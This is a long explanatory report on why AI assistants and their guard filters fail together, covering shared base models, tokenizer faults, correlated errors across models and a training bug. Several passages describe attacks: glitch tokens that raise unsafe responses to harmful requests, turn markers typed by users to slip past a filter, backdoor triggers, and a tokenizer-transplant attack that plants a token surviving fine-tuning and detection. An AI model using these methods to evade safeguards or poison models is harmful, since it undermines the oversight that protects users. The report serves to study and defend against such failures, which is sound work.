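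There seems to be no published test of whether an assistant and a guard fail together more often when they share a base model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* chose some of its guards because of their model family but scored each guard separately. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that two guards based on Qwen3 did about as well on text from their own family as on text from another.

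Two input filters with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they fail on the same requests as the assistant they protect. Suppose that an assistant complies with 5% of dangerous requests and that each filter misses 5% of them. If the first filter's misses are unrelated to the assistant's failures, the filter and the assistant both fail on 0.25% of dangerous requests. If the second filter misses 40% of the dangerous requests that the assistant would obey, both fail on 2%, eight times as many.

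Existing products are poorly suited to measuring this effect because Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard differ in fine-tuning data as well as base model. Researchers would have to fine-tune a Llama guard model and a Qwen guard model on the same examples, pair each with a Llama assistant and a Qwen assistant, and count how often both models fail together in each of the four pairs.

A backdoor from a shared base could also affect an assistant and its guard in different ways. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the trigger made a model apologise instead of answering "positive" or "negative". A guard with the same backdoor would apologise instead of answering "safe" or "unsafe", and the product could not read the apology as a verdict. A product that fails open would then let the request through. In one that fails closed, an attacker could use the trigger only to interrupt the service.

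## Shared tokenizers and chat templates

Models derived from a base model nearly always keep its tokenizer, and developers also copy tokenizers between models that they pretrain separately. A tokenizer's flaws can therefore spread to more models than those of any single base model.

### From text to numbers

The tokenizer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B turns "Hello world, this is a test." into the numbers 9906, 1917, 11, 420, 374, 264, 1296 and 13. The example comes from the documentation of *Toke(n)icer* (2025), a tool that repairs tokenizers. The tokenizer first uses a fixed pattern to split the sentence into pieces, here six words and two punctuation marks. Most words keep the space in front of them. Within each piece, it starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pairs according to a ranked list of merge rules until no rule applies. In "test", it might join "s" and "t", then "e"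 and "st". Finally, it looks up each token's number, which is 1296 for "test" with its space.

A language model uses token numbers to pick rows from its embedding table, which holds a list of learned values for each token. If the number 1296 stood for "test" and a new tokenizer gave it to "cat", the model would process the word "cat" as "test" until someone retrained it. Derived models therefore keep the original numbering.

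They keep the chat template for a similar reason. In Mistral's templates, one marker opens the user's message, another closes it, and a third ends the assistant's reply. Post-training teaches the model to answer after the marker that closes the user's message, and a different template would give it markers it had never learned. Spaces also matter, because they can change the token numbers. The first two template versions in Mistral AI's *Tokenization* differ only in the spaces before the markers.

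Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default, even when they pretrain a model from scratch and could build a new one, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026).

### Under-trained tokens

Developers create the merge rules before pretraining by repeatedly joining the most frequent pairs in a sample of text. If the sample differs from the pretraining corpus, the vocabulary can include tokens that the model rarely sees, which researchers call under-trained tokens or glitch tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, has a token for the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp". A model trained on text without that name learns almost nothing about the token and may respond to it with nonsense.

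Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find them from a model's weights. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, so the embedding row of a token that never appears drifts towards zero. An unusually short row is therefore suspicious. This doesn't work for models that use one table for both input and output, because training then changes every row. For these, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector *u*, and calculate each row *e*'s cosine distance from it:

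1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|).

A small distance means the row points in nearly the same direction as the rows for unused tokens. The next step is to prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token is confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. In OLMo, an open model, testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 most suspicious.

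| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's cl100k, extended | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's cl100k, extended | 2,450 | 2,966 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the dataset they used for pretraining, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 tokens that the model had failed to learn. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and they confirmed 178 such tokens in that model. Models that share a tokenizer can therefore have different faults, because the tokens a model fails to learn depend on its training data.

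Many faults still recur across models with related tokenizers. Land and Bartolo confirmed that the token "ForCanBeConverted" was under-trained in models from Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI, which all use versions of OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer. Their results for these models gave them a list of tokens likely to be under-trained in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights they could not inspect. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. An attacker could likewise study an open model to find text that a closed model mishandles.

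In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports that glitch tokens still occur in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in ten open models and found that 12% to 20% were glitch tokens. That range isn't comparable with Land and Bartolo's typical 0.1% to 1%, because *GlitchPatch* counts any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or measure in characters. This can include words that the model understands but whose letters it can't count.

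Some glitch tokens weaken safeguards. *GlitchPatch* inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them. When each glitch token was replaced with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, the rate fell to 6.1%. The text of the requests was the same in both cases, so their tokenization probably accounts for most of the unsafe responses.

This repair fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average without harming other tokens. Its list of replacements has to be rebuilt whenever the weights change, including when a company fine-tunes a repaired base model. A simpler repair, deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, did more harm than good. For example, without the token "rastructure", Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly.

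Developers of new models can avoid many under-trained tokens. StarCoder2, a coding model, has a token made of mistyped placeholder Latin, which Land and Bartolo traced to a single document. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) changes tokenizer training to skip or give less weight to token pairs that appear in few software projects, and reports far fewer under-trained tokens in small test models. *MUTANT* (2025) reports a similar improvement from filling the last tenth of the vocabulary with multi-word tokens. Neither method helps existing models, because they depend on their existing token numbering.

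### The Mistral pattern error

Errors can also arise in the first step, when the pattern splits the text. Mistral has its own tokenizer library, mistral-common, but many people load its models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which uses a converted copy of the tokenizer. The copy for Mistral Small 3.1 had the wrong pattern. Mistral AI described the error in *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch*, discussion 84 on the Hugging Face page of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503.

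Its example is the word "The" in single quotation marks. Mistral's library produces three tokens, not counting a marker that opens the text: a quotation mark (1039), "The" (1784) and another quotation mark (1039). The Hugging Face copy produces four because it splits "The" into "T" (1084) and "he" (1268). The wrong pattern has a rule for English contractions that separates an apostrophe and a following "t" from the next letters. The rule ignores capitalisation, so it also matches an opening quotation mark followed by "T".

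Mistral found a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens. If the rate were 0.5%, a prompt of 500 tokens would contain two or three wrong ones on average. Anyone who had fine-tuned the model with the Hugging Face copy before the fix had trained on the wrong splits. Mistral expected fine-tuning to reduce the effect over time, but warned of slower training and possibly worse performance. It gave no measurements of the damage. Correcting the pattern later could also hurt a derivative model that had adapted to the wrong one.

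Mistral Nemo, an earlier model, had a similar fault. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user reported that one version of its tokenizer split ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" into 4 tokens, while another version in the same library split it into 11. The second version was using an old splitting pattern.

Hugging Face released a fix in November 2025, listed in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.2*. It soon withdrew that release because of a problem its automated tests had missed, according to release notes reproduced by SemanticDiff.

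Transformers also began showing a warning about an "incorrect regex pattern" (the splitting pattern), with an instruction to turn on the fix_mistral_regex setting. The warning appeared for other companies' models too, and one person in discussion 84 had seen it a few thousand times with a Llama 3 tokenizer. A change in April 2026, listed in NewReleases' *Release v5.6.0*, was meant to make the check skip non-Mistral models.

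A user later reported the same warning on the Hugging Face page of Poolside's model Laguna-XS-2.1. The model's tokenizer did contain the pattern that was wrong for Mistral, but the pattern was correct for Laguna if Poolside had trained the model with it, and users could not tell whether it had. The recommended setting was harmful either way, because it left the suspect pattern in place and instead overwrote the part of the tokenizer that handles line breaks. The warning appeared only for local copies of the model, because a configuration file lacked a version number.

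A company that silenced the warning by turning on the setting for all its models could therefore have damaged several working tokenizers at once. A tokenizer can also load incorrectly even when its files are correct. In October 2026, *Toke(n)icer* added a workaround for a fault that removed the space before every word when some Llama-3-style models were loaded from a local folder.

### Transplanting a tokenizer

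Developers sometimes replace a model's tokenizer, for example to merge two models from different families. The model that receives the new tokenizer (the base) then needs an embedding row for each token that only the other model (the donor) has. A common method, used by the popular toolkit mergekit, builds these rows without training. It expresses the donor's row for each new token as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the base's rows for those shared tokens.

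Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that an attacker can exploit this method, because the same weights can give a harmless row in the donor and a harmful one in the base. For example, two shared tokens might have the rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the base. With weights of 1 and 1, the new row in the donor is (0, 0.2), which is short and lies in a direction the donor hardly uses. In the base it is (1.8, 0.6), which is much longer. A model favours tokens whose output rows align with its internal activity, so an attacker can choose weights that make the base produce the new token constantly.

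The attacker only has to add one token and its row to a donor and publish the donor. Liu and colleagues tested all 20 donor-base pairings of five small models. In 10 of them, the base produced the planted token in at least half of its responses on at least one set of prompts, while the donor did so in at most 5%. They also tested one donor, Gemma-2-2B, with 13 bases from five families. Eight of the bases produced the token in more than 99% of responses on average, while the donor did so in at most 3% on every set of prompts.

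One donor model could be a common cause of failure in unrelated models, but each base model needed its own planted row. A published donor would need 13 such rows to compromise all 13 base models, and the experiment added them one at a time.

Later processing did not reliably remove the token. Fine-tuning with adapters suppressed it mainly on prompts similar to the training data, and the models still produced it more than 87% of the time on passages from Wikipedia. Merging the compromised model with a clean one also preserved it. Land and Bartolo's detection tool missed it in all 20 pairs.

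The attacker chooses the token's text, such as an insult or a hidden tag. The token could embarrass a company or make its product useless, but the experiments did not show that it disables refusals. A developer who reads some of the model's output after the transplant would probably notice an insult in nearly every answer, but a rare or inconspicuous tag would be harder to spot.

### The same tokenizer or different ones

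Guard models usually receive text and tokenize it themselves, as those in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* do. A guard model built on the same base model as an assistant will normally split a request into the same tokens, and the two may share under-trained tokens.

When text passes through two filters in a row, a shared tokenizer is clearly a disadvantage. Suppose each filter fails to recognise 1% of dangerous words. If both fail on the same words, any word that gets past the first filter also gets past the second. If their failures are independent, an attacker has to find about 100 words that get past the first filter before one gets past both.

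Different tokenizers may also stop attacks from transferring between filters. Some attacks add a string of apparently random text to a prompt and improve the string by swapping one token at a time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that 20 tokens from the tokenizer of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, became about 35 tokens in Llama Guard's tokenizer. A swap that changes one token for a DeBERTa filter can move several token boundaries for Llama Guard, which might explain why such attacks transferred poorly between the two kinds of filter. The paper did not test this explanation, and it measured random sequences rather than attack strings.

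It is less clear whether a filter and the assistant it protects should use different tokenizers. Hiding a word from the filter helps an attacker only if the assistant can still process the word correctly. That is more likely when the tokenizers differ, because the filter's tokenizer could split the word into meaningless fragments while the assistant's keeps it as a familiar token.

Tokenization can weaken an assistant's refusals even when the assistant understands the request. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) describes cases where safety training fails to carry over when the same text is split into different tokens, and the *GlitchPatch* results are consistent with this. If a filter and an assistant share a tokenizer and this weakness, a single awkwardly tokenized string could defeat both.

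A filter can also miss an attack when its chat template differs from the assistant's. Land and Bartolo note that some tokenizers convert a control marker typed as ordinary text into the real marker. A user could type the marker that starts a new turn in the assistant's template, and a filter with another template would process it as harmless punctuation. If the two shared a template, the filter might recognise the marker, or the same trick might work on both. Removing such markers from users' text before either model receives it would avoid the problem.

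A tokenizer mismatch also complicates filters that check an answer while the assistant is writing it, such as one version of Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training this filter on labels for individual tokens. If the assistant uses another tokenizer, the product has to convert the assistant's output to text and tokenize it again for the filter, and an unfinished word may be split into different tokens once the rest of it arrives.

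On balance, different tokenizers seem better for two filters that check the same text. For a single filter in front of an assistant, sharing the assistant's tokenizer closes some gaps and opens others, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

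## Measurements of how often different models make the same errors

The experiments on poisoned data, base models and tokenizers show how a flaw can spread, but not how often existing models fail together. To measure that, researchers give several models the same inputs and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the models failed independently. They nearly always find more. It is much harder to tell how many of these joint failures come from shared components.

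### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were concerned about people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant whom every company's screening software rejects. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts more such failures when systems share components. Their measure is a ratio:

*H* = P(all models fail the same person) / (P(model 1 fails) × P(model 2 fails) × …).

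If two models each fail 10% of people, and 3% of people experience both failures, *H* is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. If the failures were independent, 1% of people would experience both, and *H* would be 1.

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of sharing training data, using German credit records and US census data. The models predicted different facts about each person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The researchers trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on a separate sample of the same size from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but *H* was usually higher when the models shared a sample. Because little else differed between the conditions, this is good evidence that shared data can cause joint failures.

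The difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source are very similar. If the same is true of language models, collecting different pages from the web may do little to make two developers' models err independently.

The results for shared base models were mixed. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more than models adapted from OpenAI's CLIP, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the photo collection, and that CLIP's broader training protected the adapted models. If so, the experiment compared the effects of sharing training data with those of sharing a base model, and included no independent models.

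In tests on text with the base model RoBERTa, failures overlapped most when developers left the base model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that adjusted all of them, so the number of weights that models share doesn't reliably predict how much their failures overlap. The text datasets had no individuals in common, so the tests compared failure rates for men and women instead of failures on the same person.

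### Commercial services

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It used records collected from 2020 to 2022, covering 11 datasets and three services per task. On every dataset, all three services failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The expected figures below, for four of the datasets, come from multiplying the three services' error rates on each dataset.

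| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |

The services for spoken commands were the most accurate of these, but multiplying their error rates underestimated how often they failed together by a factor of about 260, compared with a factor of three to five for the others.

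Better models did not reliably reduce joint failures. When a service improved, inputs that both rivals got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it corrected. On one dataset, Amazon's service corrected 78 errors that all three services had made, but began to fail on 78 other inputs that both rivals already got wrong.

Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components caused the services to fail together, because the vendors disclosed too little. They found that the services failed together more often on faces whose expressions human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed on.

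In a separate comparison on images of skin lesions, the errors of two dermatologists overlapped even more than those of two AI models. The dermatologists have no software in common, so overlapping errors alone do not prove that two systems share a technical component.

### Agreement on wrong answers

A stricter test is whether two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

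Random choice is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose that three quarters of wrong answers to each Helm question go to one option, and the rest are split evenly between the other two. When both were wrong, two models choosing independently would then give the same answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Kim and colleagues observed.

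*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* corrects for how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer. For each pair among 38 models, it estimates this from the other 36. It also compares how the two models write, using their replies to unrelated open-ended prompts. Pairs with more similar writing shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at about 0.22, but the general popularity of some wrong answers would not produce it alone.

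Kim and colleagues also found that agreement on the Hugging Face questions was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A customer who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than expected.

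On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, differing on only about four of roughly 3,100. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Tempting wrong options could hardly produce such close agreement, so it seems more likely that both products used nearly the same weights or that the leaderboard recorded one model's answers twice.

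For the study's third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of a CV and a job description. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

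### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

For two models, the error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and the correlation ρ between their errors are enough to calculate the joint failure rate:

P(both wrong) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depended on the models' error rates, which varied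 a lot between pairs.

With three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose models A, B and C each err half the time. The table gives the probability of each error pattern in three cases.

| Models that are wrong | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
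| Only A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only C | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A and B, not C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A and C, not B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B and C, not A | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In every case, any two of the models are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the rate at which all the models are wrong together is 0, 1/8 or 1/4, depending on the case. An analyst who tested safeguards only in pairs could not tell a product that stops every attack from one that lets a quarter of them through.

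The all-wrong rate also does not determine how well a majority vote works. If each question has two possible answers, the majority is wrong 3/4 of the time in case 1, half the time in case 2 and 1/4 of the time in case 3. Case 1 is the best for layered safeguards, where one success is enough, and the worst for voting.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

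### Questions that every model gets wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) directly measured the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that all the models get wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers. A system that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, cannot be right when every answer is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate.

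Of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, there were 17 (5.2%) that all 67 models got wrong. A system that always picked a correct answer when at least one model gave one would therefore have been right 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

Chen tested whether data on pairs of models could have predicted how often all the models would be wrong on the same problem. Chen used a statistical model that gives each language model a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a bell curve, and counts an error when the score falls below a threshold. Chen set the correlations between these scores to match, as closely as possible, how often each pair erred together. The statistical model predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.023, or about eight problems instead of 17. A simpler version with a single average correlation predicted 0.021. That version was accurate for two language models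 but underestimated the rate by more as Chen added others.

Chen proposes that every model fails on a share π of problems and that the models err independently on the rest, which has the same form as the earlier calculation for a compromised library. If π is 0.05 and each model errs on 20% of the other problems, the all-wrong rate is 0.088 for two models, 0.0503 for five and almost exactly 0.05 for 67. This rate can never fall below π, whereas the bell-curve model's prediction keeps falling towards zero as the number of models grows.

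The evidence for such a floor comes from few problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.081 for the all-wrong rate. In a set of 63 programming problems, all 18 models failed on the same 5, a rate of 0.079 with an interval of 0.026 to 0.176.

Question format made a large difference. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer, and none when it could choose from options. A model can pick the right option by luck. If 50 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about one in 1.8 million. A hospital's AI assistant writes its own answers, so multiple-choice tests could make a group of assistants look safer than it is.

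### Forecasts and code

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work like one forecaster with some noise added.

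That conclusion is too strong, because the measure produces high correlations even for unrelated forecasters. Spiro defined an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so both forecasters' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two people pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each person's guesses is 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

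All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Spiro suggests that overlapping web text, similar post-training or similar architectures might explain the common errors, but does not test these explanations separately.

Studies of AI-written code have a firmer basis, since a program either passes a test or fails it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining programs failed the same tests. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if they failed independently. On tests of extreme inputs,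 such as the largest permitted values, the average was 71.8%.

A single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five. The improvement over a single program was 43% of what it would have been with independent failures for three programs, and 44% for five. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%.

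Ron and colleagues reached similar conclusions using one specification and a million inputs, while Nogueira and colleagues used many problems with about 30 tests each. Nogueira and colleagues' exact percentages may not apply to everyday programming, because they excluded problems that nearly all or very few of the earlier programs solved. Their calculation also treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so some of the overlap may come from difficult tests.

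### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models can be marked wrong for the same answer because they learned from the same data or in similar ways, because the question is hard, or because the answer key is wrong and the models are right. The possibility of a wrong key is especially important when every model agrees. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and reports 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those seven had a faulty key or more than one correct option.

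Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort results most for accurate models, because these models make few real errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

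A small share of faulty labels could produce similar figures. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge truly errs on 3% of pairs, independently of the others. Each judge then appears right on 92.3% of pairs, the correlation between two judges' apparent errors is 0.59, and they appear to err together about eight times as often as they would if their apparent errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels by reversing up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran this test on weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few extra apparent errors made little difference. The same test would be more informative about GPT, Claude and Grok if experts first checked the pairs that all three got wrong.

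Chen's mathematics result is open to a similar doubt. If nine of the 17 problems had faulty answers, the true all-wrong rate would be about 0.024, close to the statistical model's prediction of 0.023. The prediction would also fall somewhat, because the faulty problems raised the pairwise correlations.

Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without an answer key by asking models to judge two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

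*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) separates the effect of question difficulty from other causes of shared errors. It uses questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with an expected number below one if their errors were independent. Kohli then grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within the groups. This preserved the effect of difficulty for people but removed any other connection between the models. The average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

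The test shows that the models' shared errors have little to do with which questions are hard for people. Some questions may still be hard for models but not for people. Hossain and colleagues tried to control for this by using weaker models to measure difficulty, and the correlation between the leading models' errors on RewardBench hardly changed. But the weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, so they were a poor guide to which questions are hard for the leading models.

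In the varying-difficulty model, a question's difficulty is the share of models that get it wrong. A gap in the training data that models share can make a question hard for all of them, so difficulty in this sense is not an alternative to shared training data as an explanation for models making the same errors.

### Shared data and shared methods

Experimenters can separate the effects of data and methods by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Bommasani and colleagues changed the data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, changed the methods, training seven image classifiers on the same small set of pictures. Two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of classifier. Shared data was therefore not enough to make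 errors closely related when the methods differed greatly.

Leading language models differ much less in method, since nearly all use the transformer architecture and similar post-training. Hossain and colleagues tested one common type of post-training, in which models learn from preferences between answers, on three small open models. The average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Preference training alone is therefore less likely to explain the high correlations between leading models, though those models receive far more of it.

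A more decisive experiment would be to pretrain models on each combination of two corpora and two training methods, then test them on questions with carefully checked answers. If models with the same corpus shared more errors than models with the same method, data would be the stronger cause. The corpora would need to come from different sources, because two samples of the web might be nearly equivalent.

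### Older models and those of 2026

Many of the best-known figures come from older models. Kim and colleagues published their study in 2025, and Spiro's forecasting study used GPT-4o. Chen's group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Hossain and colleagues tested still newer models. In all these studies, models from different companies often made the same errors, so the problem persists in newer models.

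Choosing models from different companies also seems to bring little benefit with newer models. On the harder of two question sets, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.40 within a company's model family and 0.38 between families. Hossain and colleagues found 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies.

It is less certain that greater accuracy itself makes errors more alike. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from faulty questions, which raises the measured correlation even if real errors are no more similar. But Hossain and colleagues also tested judgements about safety, where leading models had much more correlated errors than weaker ones despite being only slightly more accurate. GPT, Claude and Grok were right on 71% of these pairs, with an error correlation of 0.60, while five small open models were right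 on 65%, with a correlation of 0.29. The leading models may have learned similar ideas of what is safe, or they may often be right where the human labels are wrong.

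## Incidents caused by bugs and copied code in shared software

When a software bug makes several systems fail, engineers can often find the faulty code and work out which systems ran it, whereas statistics on shared errors seldom show what caused them. The faults below were all accidental, unlike those in software releases that attackers have tampered with.

### The gradient accumulation error

In October 2024, developers learned that many popular training programs calculated a basic average incorrectly.

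A training program adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples. Large batches need a lot of memory, so developers often split a batch into mini-batches, process them one at a time, add up the gradients and only then adjust the weights. This technique, gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

The program adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token. The faulty programs averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, this gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5. The correct figure is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens, (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1.

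The mistake changes how much each token influences the model. All 100 tokens should have a weight of 1/100. The faulty rule gives each token in the short mini-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/180, so the model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by a company that makes fine-tuning software, describes how developers found the error. A researcher first noticed it in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024, when training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on full batches. More precise arithmetic did not remove the difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding caused it. Unsloth then split batches of 16 examples in different ways and found that the loss was higher with more mini-batches. When it removed the division by the number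 of tokens, the results matched, so the fault had to be in that division.

Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of its length. If the 10 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens had a mean loss of 2.0, the faulty rule would give 1.5, which is lower than the correct value of 1.9.

The error disappears when every mini-batch has the same number of tokens that the model is learning to predict, because only those tokens count towards the average. Pretraining may therefore have suffered less than fine-tuning, since developers often fill pretraining sequences to a fixed length. A guard model trained to answer only "safe" or "unsafe" would have almost the same number of these tokens in every mini-batch, but an assistant trained to write answers of different lengths would not. A company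 could therefore train both with the same faulty library and damage only the assistant.

Unsloth released a correction on 15 October and helped Hugging Face correct its own training software within two days. Corrections to other frameworks were still in progress. The error can also return when developers write their own loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, they have to include the token count in the function, or the program divides by the number of mini-batches instead.

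Updating the software did not fix models that developers had already trained, and nobody seems to have estimated how much worse those models were. Unsloth measured how much the error changed the weights of a small adapter, but not whether it changed the model's answers.

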